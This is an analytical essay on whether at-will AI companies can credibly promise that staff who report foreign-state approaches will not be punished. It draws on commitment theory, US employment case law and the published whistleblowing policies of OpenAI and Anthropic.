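# Whether at-will private employers can credibly promise not to punish staff who report foreign pressure

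## The promise, the at-will rule and the employee who must decide

At-will employment is the default in the United States, so either side may usually end the employment at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. AI companies that employ people on those terms also have reason to want early news of any foreign approach, meaning a request, offer or threat that someone makes to an employee or the employee's family on behalf of a foreign state. To get that news, a company can make a no-fault promise, which is a promise that reporting a foreign approach will not itself lead to any penalty. But an employer who may dismiss anyone for no reason can also dismiss an employee who reported, and employees know this when they decide whether to report.

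A hypothetical researcher at a private AI company in San Francisco is a foreign national whose visa depends on the company's sponsorship. Her mother mentions on the phone that two officials came to the flat and politely asked what her daughter works on and when she would next be home. Nobody has asked the researcher for anything, and she has given nothing away. In its security policy, the company asks staff to report such contacts and says that nobody will suffer for doing so.

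The case is hypothetical, but AI companies now expect pressure of this sort. Anthropic, a private-sector company whose shares have traded publicly since November 2026, warned in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes foreign spies targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a stranger uses romance to get close to an employee,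 had nearly doubled in a year. This is only one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the other reports.

The researcher's background is not unusual either. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how AI companies should screen staff, cites a finding that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure is more than three years old and includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share on visas must be smaller. But naturalised citizens can also have parents abroad, so the wider group is the relevant one for pressure through families. The same article reports that 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The companies do not publish their own figures.

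### What a report is worth, and what it could cost

The company has no other good way to learn about the visit, because it happened in a flat in another country and monitoring the researcher's laptop would not show it. If she reports it, the security team learns that a foreign state knows who she is and has found her parents, and it can check whether colleagues from the same country have had similar visits. The team also learns this while she still has nothing to confess. She would find it much harder to come forward a month later, after the state had asked her for something and she had perhaps done it a small favour.

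Reports are also useful when the employee has little more than a hunch. An engineer in Google's AI division told the Times that a stranger approached him at a New York gym, said her home town was close to his, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. The encounter "felt off", so he told Google's security team, which eventually told him she was probably a spy. Many hunches will come to nothing. According to IANS, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which collects such reports from defence contractors and universities with security clearances, identified roughly 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, compared with more than 22,000 suspicious-contact reports. If the incidents came out of those reports, about seven in eight reports led to no identified incident. A company that wants to learn of the real cases therefore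 has to persuade employees to come forward with very little evidence.

Against this the researcher has to set what she could lose. Retaliation covers any harm to an employee done because of a report, and dismissal is only the most visible kind:

- She could lose her job, either directly or in a layoff that happens to include her.
- The company could withdraw her access to unreleased models. A researcher without access can keep her title and salary and have almost nothing to do.
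- Her manager could move her to a less important project, and her next promotion would probably go with the old one.
- She could forfeit unvested equity, the shares that become hers only if she is still employed on certain dates. A dismissal in the week before such a date is expensive.
- The company could stop sponsoring her visa, which might oblige her to leave the country.
- A former manager could give her a cool reference, or let slip the words "security issue" to another AI company. There are not many employers for her kind of work.

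Some of these require only changing a setting in an access system, and a manager could defend nearly all of them as ordinary caution.

### What the at-will rule permits

If an employee has no written contract, the employer can generally fire them for "good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all" (Muhl 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Every state except Montana presumes that employment is at will, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). An at-will employer can also cut pay or end benefits without notice.

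In California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, a statute sets the at-will presumption. The California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024) lets either party end a job with no specified term by giving notice to the other. A court therefore presumes that the employment is at will, and an employee who disputes this has to point to an agreement or a law that provides otherwise.

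The California Supreme Court's decision in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000) shows how much freedom this leaves the employer. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than twenty years, with steady raises and generally good reviews, when it closed his unit and let him go in 1993. He argued, among other things, that the duty of good faith implied in every contract barred Bechtel from dismissing him arbitrarily. The court disagreed, holding that an at-will employer may act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently", without warning or fair procedure, and that the duty of good faith cannot add protections to which the parties never agreed.

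The at-will rule has three usual exceptions. An employer and employee can limit the grounds for dismissal by contract, either in express words or through conduct that shows they both meant to. Courts in most states bar dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing an employee for refusing to commit perjury or for reporting a crime. Statutes forbid dismissal for listed reasons, including race, disability and some kinds of whistleblowing.

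None of these exceptions plainly covers the researcher. She has no contract term about foreign approaches unless the security policy counts as one. Her employer has done nothing wrong for her to report, and she may not be able to name any US law that her parents' visitors broke. The company could still make use of the contract exception, though. The California Supreme Court observed in *Guz* that an agreement may restrict the employer more tightly in some situations than in others. A company could therefore bind itself on foreign approaches and remain an at-will employer in everything else.

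### Why a sincere promise can fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because whoever made it could not break it later, or would lose too much by doing so. Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, illustrated the idea with the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation along with the right to sue. Although no company wants to be sued, nobody would lend money to one that no court could hold to its word, so the right to be sued is, in his phrase, "the power to make a promise". By this reasoning, an employer who makes sure that none of its staff policies are enforceable avoids some lawsuits but makes its promises less credible.

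Sincerity is not enough to make a promise credible. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him. But once free, the prisoner will have every reason to talk, and the two may find no way to bind him to his promise. The company in the researcher's case is in the prisoner's position. It may mean every word of its promise and still be unable to prove that it will want to keep it afterwards.

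Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best in advance is not the plan its maker will want to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977) described the problem for economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, and their example of patents fits the present case closely. Before an invention exists, a government does well to promise the inventor a temporary monopoly, because otherwise nobody will do the work. Once the invention exists, the public would gain more if everyone could copy it. A government that decided afresh at that point would refuse the patent, and inventors who expected this would not invent.

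With the researcher the sequence runs as follows:

1. The company does not yet know about the visit. Its best outcome is that she reports and keeps her place, since she will stay silent if she expects to lose it. It promises leniency.
2. She reports. The company now has the information, and nothing it does to her can take the information away again.
3. The company considers her position afresh. She has done nothing wrong, but a foreign state has found her parents and could use them against her. Moving her away from sensitive work, or out of the company, would lower that risk at the price of one researcher.
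4. The researcher can work through these steps herself before she says anything. If she expects the third, she keeps quiet, and the company loses a report for which leniency would have been a cheap price.

Let V be the value of the report to the company, R the risk and trouble of keeping the reporter in her position, and D the damage the company would suffer by breaking its promise. Before the report is made, the company stands to gain from a promise it will keep whenever V is greater than R. Once it has the report, it has V whether or not it keeps the promise, so it keeps it only if D is greater than R. When R is larger than D but smaller than V, the company therefore has reason to make the promise and later to break it. Most proposals for making the promise credible would raise D, though some instead take the decision away from the company.

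Her calculation is stricter because she has much more at stake. If losing her job would be twenty times as bad for her as carrying the secret alone, she should report only if she thinks the chance of punishment is below one in twenty. She therefore needs much more assurance than a promise that most staff think the company would probably keep.

Kydland and Prescott also showed that the problem disappears if people's earlier choices do not depend on what they expect to happen later, or if the policymaker's success does not depend on those choices. The first condition may hold for some employees, who would report out of loyalty or fear of the foreign state whatever they think the company will do. But a company that relies on them will hear least from the people with the most to lose. The second condition does not hold, because a company that asks for reports cannot say that it does not care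 whether it gets them.

The argument doesn't require the company to be short-sighted or malicious. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that their policymaker weighs the whole future, but nothing makes the later decision-maker count how the decision affects choices people made earlier, based on what they expected it to be. In a company, the later decision-maker may well be a different person. Constantin notes that Anthropic has hired people with a background in US intelligence to monitor its own employees. An officer whose job is to reduce insider risk will look at R first, with real cases in mind such as that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft after he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure. The government may also put pressure on the company. Just Security recounts how an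 export directive led Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off its own foreign staff from two of its models.

Schelling himself replies that many agreements hold only because each side values the future dealings that cheating would destroy. A company that expects to need more reports has a reason to treat the first reporter well. But he also points out that people cannot always observe whether a promise was kept. If the researcher loses her post in a reorganisation four months after her report, the reorganisation may be the real reason or a pretext, a lawful reason given to hide an unlawful or forbidden one. Her colleagues cannot tell which, so D may be small even at a company that cares a good deal about its reputation.

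### Binding and believable

A promise is binding if someone, such as a court or an arbitrator, can enforce it, and believable if the employee expects the company to keep it.

Suppose the researcher's contract gives her two years' pay and all her unvested shares if the company dismisses her for reporting a foreign approach. A court would enforce this clause, so the promise is binding. She has read it, but she thinks the company would blame a reorganisation for her dismissal and that she would be out of the country long before any hearing. She therefore does not report the approach, and the company learns nothing from her despite the clause.

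A promise can also be believable without being enforceable. After two decades of raises and good reviews, someone in John Guz's position could reasonably have expected to keep his job as long as he did it well. Bechtel National's president testified that, as he understood it, the company dismissed people only for good reason or for lack of work. The California Supreme Court held that neither the long service nor the unwritten practice amounted to a contract, though it left open a narrower claim based on Bechtel's written layoff rules. Similarly, if an AI company's head of security had handled a dozen reports and every reporter was still in their job, staff would have good grounds to believe her but nothing to enforce if her successor treated reporters differently.

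The company mainly needs staff to believe its promise, because they are then more likely to report, whereas the researcher needs to be able to enforce it. She needs this only after she has reported, when it is too late to bargain for it. A promise she believes but cannot enforce is therefore more dangerous to her than one she doubts, because she will act on it.

### Five views of the promise

People who think the problem can be solved disagree about how. Some think the company can bind itself by contract, with a term that a court will enforce and a penalty large enough to deter retaliation. Others rely on reputation and self-interest, arguing that managers know that if they punish one employee for reporting, the next will stay silent. A third group thinks the report should go first to someone with no stake in removing the employee, such as an ombuds (a confidential, neutral adviser inside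 the organisation but outside the management chain) or a lawyer or hotline outside the company. Supporters of legislation answer that only a statute can forbid retaliation in terms the employer cannot weaken through drafting. Sceptics think the promise offers little protection in any of these forms, because an at-will employer can always find another reason to dismiss someone.

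## The view that an at-will employer's promise is worth little

Sceptics argue that even a sincere promise is worth little, because a published policy usually gives the employee no right that a court will enforce. She therefore depends on the company's goodwill just when the company has most reason to withdraw it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in 2024 to support people who raise concerns inside AI companies, makes this case in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI says an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if the company explicitly grants them and does not disclaim them in the employment contract. US technology companies routinely include such a disclaimer in an offer letter or handbook, stating that company policies are not a contract and often adding that employment is at will.

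AIWI therefore tells staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise anything serious with their employer. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by a whistleblower lawyer, goes further and advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general. It is most wary of channels run by a company's legal department, because those lawyers must act for the company.

The legal argument for this advice is much stronger than some of the numbers behind it. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) states that in 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, the employee had first reported inside the company. But most people report internally first anyway, including about three-quarters of those in the SEC's successful cases, and the figure leaves out everyone whose internal report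 ended quietly. It therefore does not show how likely an employee is to suffer for reporting.

### A promise the court would not enforce

Merck, the drug company, hired Jennifer Scott as an at-will sales representative in 1992. In her last years there she clashed with her supervisor, William Liberato, who gave her poor reviews and put her on a performance improvement plan. She challenged some of his instructions and eventually reported him to Merck's Office of Ethics. According to Fierce Pharma's trade-press article *Merck wins back $500K in retaliation lawsuit*, officials found that he had violated company policy, but Merck let him keep reviewing her performance even after he moved to another job. Merck dismissed her in January 2008.

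Scott sued for breach of contract, relying on two documents that Merck issued after hiring her. In its Code of Conduct, Merck stated plainly that anyone who raised a business practice issue "will be protected from retaliation", and that raising a concern in good faith could not be a basis for dismissal, demotion or loss of benefits. In a separate ethics policy, it said just as plainly that retaliation "will not be tolerated" and that anyone who retaliated would face discipline.

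Merck argued in court that these words were "merely aspirational" and pointed to its disclaimers, according to the trial judge's memorandum in *Jennifer R. Scott v. Merck & Co., Inc*. The judge disagreed because he thought Merck had promised "an identifiable and unambiguous benefit", which broad disclaimers could not take away. The jury then found that Merck had dismissed Scott in retaliation for going to the Office of Ethics, and awarded her $555,000.

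In November 2012 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, reversed the judgment. Judge Agee explained the reasoning in *Jennifer Scott v. Merck & Company, Incorporated* (2012). Under Maryland law, an employee who wants to enforce a policy as a contract has to show that it limited the employer's freedom to dismiss her and also that she justifiably relied on it. If the employer has clearly and conspicuously disclaimed any contract, her reliance is not justified, however firm the policy sounds. Merck could point to two disclaimers:

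- In her job application, Scott had acknowledged that she could leave "at any time and for any reason" and that Merck kept a similar right.
- In its policies for managers, which applied to her too, Merck stated that employment was at will. It added that staff should not view any company policy as creating "promises or any contractual rights" to a job of fixed length or to specific benefits.

Neither disclaimer was in the same document as the promise, and the passages the appeals court relied on do not mention retaliation. The court held that the placement did not matter. The trial judge had started with the promise and asked whether the disclaimers were strong enough to undo it. Because the appeals court considered the disclaimers first and found them clear, it did not have to decide whether the promise would otherwise have been binding.

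The appeals court decided the case on the disclaimers and did not rule on Merck's argument that the evidence did not support the verdict. Scott had persuaded a jury that Merck retaliated against her, which is usually the hardest part of such a case, but she received nothing.

Few employees get that far. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that it would be hard for her to prove retaliation. Under the reasoning in the Merck case, an employee who relied only on a company policy could prove retaliation and still lose.

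The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, even within the Fourth Circuit, and it concerns only Maryland law. In a footnote, Agee warned of "troubling consequences" if a broad disclaimer could cancel in advance any guarantee an employer gave later. He quoted a 1980 Michigan decision, where the court reasoned that an employer who announces a policy to get better work from its staff "may not treat its promise as illusory". That reasoning suits a no-fault promise well, since a company makes the promise to get reports. But Agee left the question to Maryland's courts and legislature.

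Courts elsewhere have ruled inconsistently on such claims, as Fierce Pharma noted at the time. Shulman Rogers, a law firm, told its readers that Merck had won because it used appropriate disclaimers, and that lawyers often advise employers to restate at-will status in offer letters and handbooks. A company that follows this advice for reasons unrelated to foreign pressure may also disclaim its no-fault promise without noticing.

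### What California law adds

California's courts are somewhat more favourable to employees. They allow a jury to infer a contract from a company's policy manual, and they treat it as a question of fact whether employees reasonably understood a promise as binding. But a signed offer letter can remove much of this protection. In the California Supreme Court case *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, Brook Dore had countersigned a letter that described his employment as at will and defined this as either side's right to end it "at any time". He argued that the letter was ambiguous because it did not say whether the employer needed a reason. The court found no ambiguity, and Dore lost without a trial, according to the law firm Proskauer (2006).

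But Dore wanted a general requirement of good cause. A promise not to dismiss someone for one reason is much narrower, and an employee could argue that it is compatible with an at-will letter. The argument is reasonable, but employees should ask a lawyer before relying on it to report a foreign approach.

Even a policy that binds the company may not last. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers in 1986 that it would offer them reassignment and retraining if their jobs disappeared. It promised to keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. In 1990 it warned managers that the policy might not survive, and in October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Sixty former managers sued, but all except eight had signed away their claims. Against those eight, Pacific Bell claimed that it could end the policy even if no change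 had materially affected its business plan, and it chose not to argue that one had.

In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that an employer may end a standing policy of indefinite duration if the policy has been in force for a reasonable time, the employer gives reasonable notice, and the change does not interfere with benefits that have already vested, such as a pension. The employer does not have to pay for the change or get each employee's agreement. Employees accept the new terms by continuing to work after the notice.

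The dissenters objected that this made an employer's promise "only as good as the employer's desire to keep" it. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it did not intend the condition as an easy way out, but the majority treated the condition as too vague to restrain the company. A minority of states agree with the dissenters. A year earlier, Arizona's highest court ruled that an employer cannot change a binding handbook term without the employees' consent. The company in that case had laid people off ten days after rewriting its layoff rules.

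Still, *Asmus* gives employees more protection than sceptics sometimes acknowledge. Chin wrote that Pacific Bell had to follow its policy while it was in force, and that the promise was "fully enforceable until terminated or modified". If the researcher's company had made a binding no-fault promise, the company could not cancel it the afternoon she reported her parents' visitors.

It is less clear whether the promise still protects an employee who made her report before the company cancelled the policy. Suppose she reports in March, the company announces in April that the policy will end in July, and in August it dismisses her because of the report. She could argue that the company asked for one act in exchange for its promise, and that she completed the act while the promise stood. Pacific Bell, by contrast, had asked its managers for continuing work and had given them job security while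 the policy lasted. Her employer would reply that protection from dismissal never vests, and Chin observed that no court had treated a private employer's job-security policy as a vested benefit. *Asmus* does not settle the point. A company that wanted to reassure her could settle it by stating that the promise continues to cover every report made while it was in force.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

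OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may report misconduct or AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct by OpenAI's own people, or by outsiders it works with, such as suppliers, that breaks the law or company policy or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The company protects reports made in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

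OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, as "any adverse action" taken because someone used the policy or to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is unavoidable, since otherwise a poor performer could avoid any consequences by filing a report, but a hostile manager would also use it to disguise retaliation. Scott's dismissal followed negative reviews and a performance improvement plan, and Merck could have described all of that as performance management.

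After checking for conflicts of interest, OpenAI sends a report of misconduct to an internal team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues such as HR, then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In some types of cases, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation. Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company. To OpenAI's credit, no clause allows anyone there to grant exceptions to the ban on retaliation. But the company does not offer compensation or reinstatement to employees who suffer retaliation.

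Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. As AIWI described it on publication, staff can report anonymously through an outside vendor's system, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. Anthropic also commits to checking its own compliance, including through external reviews, which no other leading AI company had publicly done.

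Anthropic stated that it considers internal reports of RSP breaches legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell on what legal basis, and it planned to ask. The basis matters because a company cannot create a statutory protection by announcing one. An employee's position depends on existing law if Anthropic meant that such a law protects these reports, or on her contract and any disclaimer in it if Anthropic meant that it was binding itself.

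Anthropic covers other kinds of wrongdoing in separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. Some of their content is known from *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of several AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades such companies on safety. Anthropic answered that its rules covered breaches of law and of its safety framework, credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading statements about its AI. It also reported penalties for staff who retaliate and a set procedure for investigating complaints of retaliation.

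The Future of Life Institute also asked whether each policy set out concrete remedies for the victim, such as compensation, reinstatement or a transfer. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered, and none selected that option. All but xAI said they would punish the person who retaliated. That may deter a manager, but it does little for an employee who has lost her shares and her visa.

### Why the researcher falls outside both policies

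If the researcher worked at OpenAI, the policy would not clearly cover the visit to her parents. The two officials are not OpenAI's staff or suppliers, so their conduct does not fit the definition of misconduct. She also does not believe that an OpenAI model is about to harm anyone.

She has some grounds for claiming protection. OpenAI invites staff to speak up about anything that "feels off" and might break a law or create a serious safety risk to the company, and it asks those unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway. It also lists its security investigators among the people who receive reports. A well-disposed manager would treat her as protected. But a company that later wanted to get rid of her could point to its definition of good faith, which requires a belief about misconduct or AI safety that she doesn't hold.

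If she had seen a colleague copying restricted files for a foreign government, the policy would plainly protect her report, because OpenAI lists the removal of internal information among its examples of misconduct. It is much less clear that the policy protects her when she reports that the same government has approached her own family.

The position is worse still for an employee who has already given something away. Someone who answered a few of a stranger's harmless-looking questions, and later realised who was asking, would have to report their own possible breach of confidentiality. OpenAI prohibits punishment for raising a concern, but it does not offer leniency for conduct that the concern reveals. A full no-fault promise would have to cover such conduct, at least for small and early mistakes.

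At Anthropic, the RSP policy would help her only if the visit revealed a breach of the RSP, such as a missed security commitment. A visit to a flat abroad is not itself a breach by Anthropic. In July 2026 Anthropic listed three main channels through which its staff can report AI safety-related concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for RSP breaches. She could probably post in the forum, but few people would want to use it to describe a foreign government's interest in their parents.

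Companies wrote these documents for whistleblowers, who accuse someone inside the organisation, but the researcher accuses nobody. The Future of Life Institute's survey rests on the same assumption, and its list of reportable concerns doesn't include an outsider's approach to an employee. A company may well cover such approaches in a private security policy, as the researcher's hypothetical employer does. In that case she should check whether the whistleblowing policy's ban on retaliation also covers reports made under the security policy.

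### The campaign to publish, and AIWI's verdict

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after a public row over exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to get the others to do the same, and Anthropic published its RSP policy that December. In January 2026 AIWI still counted xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that had not published, though Google's general code of conduct is public.

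Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told the news site Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when the site asked whether they would publish.

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. AIWI preliminarily found that the new 13-page version significantly or partially addressed eight of the recommendations, including three of the five it had marked as critical. It welcomed the larger role for the Compliance team, the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines, and called the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company.

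AIWI found no binding language that would make the ban on retaliation enforceable beyond what statutes already require, and no warning to employees that the commitment might be voluntary. It also found no way to appeal an outcome, and no promise that the company would not use attorney-client privilege to withhold its internal discussions of a report. An employee might need those discussions to prove retaliation.

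The first level of transparency in *AI Companies*, the open call from AIWI's campaign, includes a clear statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, and for whom. This is a better test than a policy's length, since Merck's wording was already clear and specific. The same page quotes an anonymous survey of insiders. One employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking what the procedures were. A few quotations don't show how common such fears are, but employees who are afraid to ask about a policy will not make many reports under it.

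### What a policy can do without a court

Companies reply that a policy guides managers whether or not a court would enforce it. Most decisions about an employee never reach a court. A manager annoyed by a report has to consider his own position and how HR and the Compliance team will react, and a written rule gives them grounds to stop him. OpenAI's policy makes most sense as this kind of guidance. It requires managers to pass concerns on promptly and to make people feel safe raising them, and anyone who retaliates faces discipline up to dismissal. OpenAI (2026) presents the policy as one that "protects employees' rights" to raise issues.

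This reply has some merit, and court cases are a poor way to test it. When a policy works, the manager doesn't retaliate, the employee keeps her job and nobody sues, so almost all the known cases are failures. In one of them, Merck's ethics officials upheld a complaint against a supervisor, and the company then left him in charge of the complainant's reviews. The case shows that a strongly worded policy can fail to guide the people it is meant for, but not how often that happens.

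The reply is weaker for the researcher than for an ordinary whistleblower. Such a policy works by letting the company discipline a manager who acts against its wishes. If the company itself wants the researcher away from sensitive work, there is no disobedient manager to discipline. To protect her in that case, the company would have to limit its own freedom to act, which at-will disclaimers exist to preserve. It could still do so by writing an exception into the disclaimers, since it drafts them.

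## The view that a company can bind itself by contract

Supporters of using a contract start from that exception, since an employer can sign away its at-will freedom entirely or for one purpose. Companies often do something similar for senior executives, whose contracts provide severance pay and early vesting of shares if the company dismisses them without cause. An AI company could give the researcher a narrower signed promise not to penalise her for reporting a foreign approach, with a payment due if it broke that promise. The company could still dismiss her for poor work or because it had cancelled her project.

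Such a contract raises D, the damage the company suffers by breaking its promise, and reduces what the researcher stands to lose. In the earlier example, losing her job was twenty times as bad as silence, so she could accept at most a one-in-twenty chance of punishment. If she were certain to be compensated for four-fifths of that loss, the rest would be only four times as bad as silence, and she could accept up to a one-in-four chance. The contract can therefore make reporting sensible for her even if the company becomes only slightly more likely to keep its word.

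### Three ways to make the promise binding

A company can bind itself most directly with an express term. Under a just-cause clause, it may dismiss the researcher only for listed reasons, such as serious misconduct or a genuine lack of work. This restricts the company heavily, because the clause applies to every dismissal, yet it does not stop anyone from cutting off her access or ending her visa sponsorship. The clause also protects her less than it seems to, because an employer who dismisses someone for misconduct need not prove that the misconduct happened. The California Supreme Court held in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998) that the employer needs only an honest and reasonable belief, reached after an appropriate investigation. A term written only for foreign approaches would restrict the company less and could cover all the penalties the researcher fears.

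If the company has signed nothing of this kind, she can argue that its policy became an implied contract. This argument goes back to *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980), the Michigan decision that Judge Agee quoted in the Merck case. The court held that an employer creates a situation "instinct with an obligation" when it leads staff to believe that its policies are established and apply fairly to everyone. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court reached a similar result for a man who received his personnel manual a month after he was hired, and told judges to read promises of job security as employees would reasonably understand them.

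The New Jersey court also said employers could avoid this outcome by stating prominently that the manual contained no promises and that they could still dismiss anyone without cause. Many soon added such disclaimers. Pedersen's *A Subjective Approach to Contracts?* (2008) compares disclaimer cases that had similar facts but opposite results. Courts that sided with the employer tended to ask what it had intended by the disclaimer, while courts that sided with the employee asked what the handbook had led staff to expect. Some courts have also rejected disclaimers that were unclearly worded, obscurely placed or not properly communicated to staff.

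A detailed promise has a better chance against a general disclaimer. In *Hall v. City of Plainview* (2021), a city had dismissed a liquor-store manager and refused to pay him for 1,778 hours of unused leave, citing a handbook statement that its policies were not contract terms. The Minnesota Supreme Court found the disclaimer ambiguous when set against more than a page of precise rules on earning and cashing out leave, according to SHRM, a human-resources association. The manager's claim was easier to make than one about dismissal because he sought pay for work he had already done, but the researcher would also have done her part before the company broke its promise.

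In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), an executive told his company that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. The California Supreme Court let him pursue an implied-contract claim based on his nearly seven years' service, assurances of job security and the company's written termination guidelines. It rejected his public-policy claim because it thought his report had served only the company's private interest. If a court took the same view of the researcher's report, she would have to rely on what the company had promised.

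In *Guz*, the same court wrote that a handbook disclaimer does not always settle the question, though judges cannot ignore it. But if the researcher signed an at-will offer letter, as Brook Dore did, an implied contract is a weak basis for her decision.

Her third option is promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. This suits her situation well, because the company asked her to disclose something and she cannot take the disclosure back. But a disclaimer can make her reliance unreasonable. Pospis Law's *Employer Handbook Did Not Create Contractual Rights* (2013) describes an employee who argued that her employer's policies and a training video barred retaliation. She had acknowledged that the handbook policies were "only guidelines", and the court held that she could not reasonably have relied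 on them.

The promise must also be definite. In July 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled against Ramon Pons, a part-time supervisor at UPS. The company had dismissed a colleague after Pons reported her for threats and a racial slur, then dismissed Pons after she reported him for using the same slur. He argued that UPS had committed itself to giving warnings first. *Handbook Saves Employer from Contract Claims* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the judge pointed to disclaimers in three company documents. The judge also found that supervisors had said only that warnings "should be used", which was not a clear and definite promise. A company that wants employees to rely on its no-fault promise should therefore write "will not" rather than "should not".

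### The Leyden case

In 2000 Christine Leyden, a registered nurse, joined the American Accreditation Healthcare Commission (URAC), a non-profit that accredits health plans. She rose to Chief Accreditation Officer without a formal employment agreement. In June 2012 URAC hired William Vandervennet as chief operating officer, a post she had wanted. By her account, he and his deputy ended her direct access to the board, replaced other female executives with younger men, and belittled and physically intimidated women who disagreed with them. When the human resources director asked whether she had called this an "Old Boys' Network", she replied that she had not used the phrase but agreed with it.

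Leyden also alleged that she had complained about two board members. She believed the chair had sought improper access to information that health-care companies submitted to URAC and had tried to influence URAC's review of his own company, UnitedHealth. She objected to the vice-chair's alleged role in contract talks between URAC and the vice-chair's company. URAC dismissed Leyden in January 2013, and she sued.

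URAC had promised in its whistleblower policy that no employee who reported improper activities in good faith "shall suffer" for it. It had also promised in its grievance policy not to penalise anyone, "formally or informally", for a complaint made in a reasonable and professional way. But it had stated in its handbook that the document was not a contract and conferred no contractual rights. URAC asked the court to dismiss the whole case, arguing that Leyden was an at-will employee who disagreed with its new direction.

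In *Leyden v. American Accreditation Healthcare Commission/URAC* (2015), Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss an employee's contract claims. He accepted that employers in the District may disclaim any intention to be bound, but said a disclaimer may fail if it is "rationally at odds" with the employer's other language. He thought URAC's disclaimer was, because letting it cancel the whistleblower policy's protection from retaliation would make the policy "meaningless". He wrote that URAC had made the promise and "cannot now argue it was not bound to honor it". URAC also objected that Leyden had not put her concerns in writing, but its policy only encouraged employees to do so. Cooper let her pursue estoppel as an alternative, in case the policy was not a contract.

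Cooper did dismiss her claim that the firing violated public policy. She could not cite a statute or regulation that specifically prohibited what she said the board members had done, and he knew of no anti-retaliation law that covered her complaints about them. URAC's own promises were the only protection she had left for those complaints. The researcher might be in the same position.

The decision only resolved a motion to dismiss, so Cooper had to assume that Leyden's account was true and decide whether it could support a claim. He did not find that URAC had retaliated against her, and he awarded her nothing. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a trial court.

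This view had some support in local precedent. In *Strass v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Mid-Atlantic* (2000), a jury awarded $525,047 for disability discrimination and breach of contract to a public affairs director whom the health insurer Kaiser had dismissed. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the District's highest court sided with the director. Kaiser had disclaimed any contract in the introduction to its personnel manual, but elsewhere it had used mandatory language and set out steps for managers to follow before dismissing anyone.

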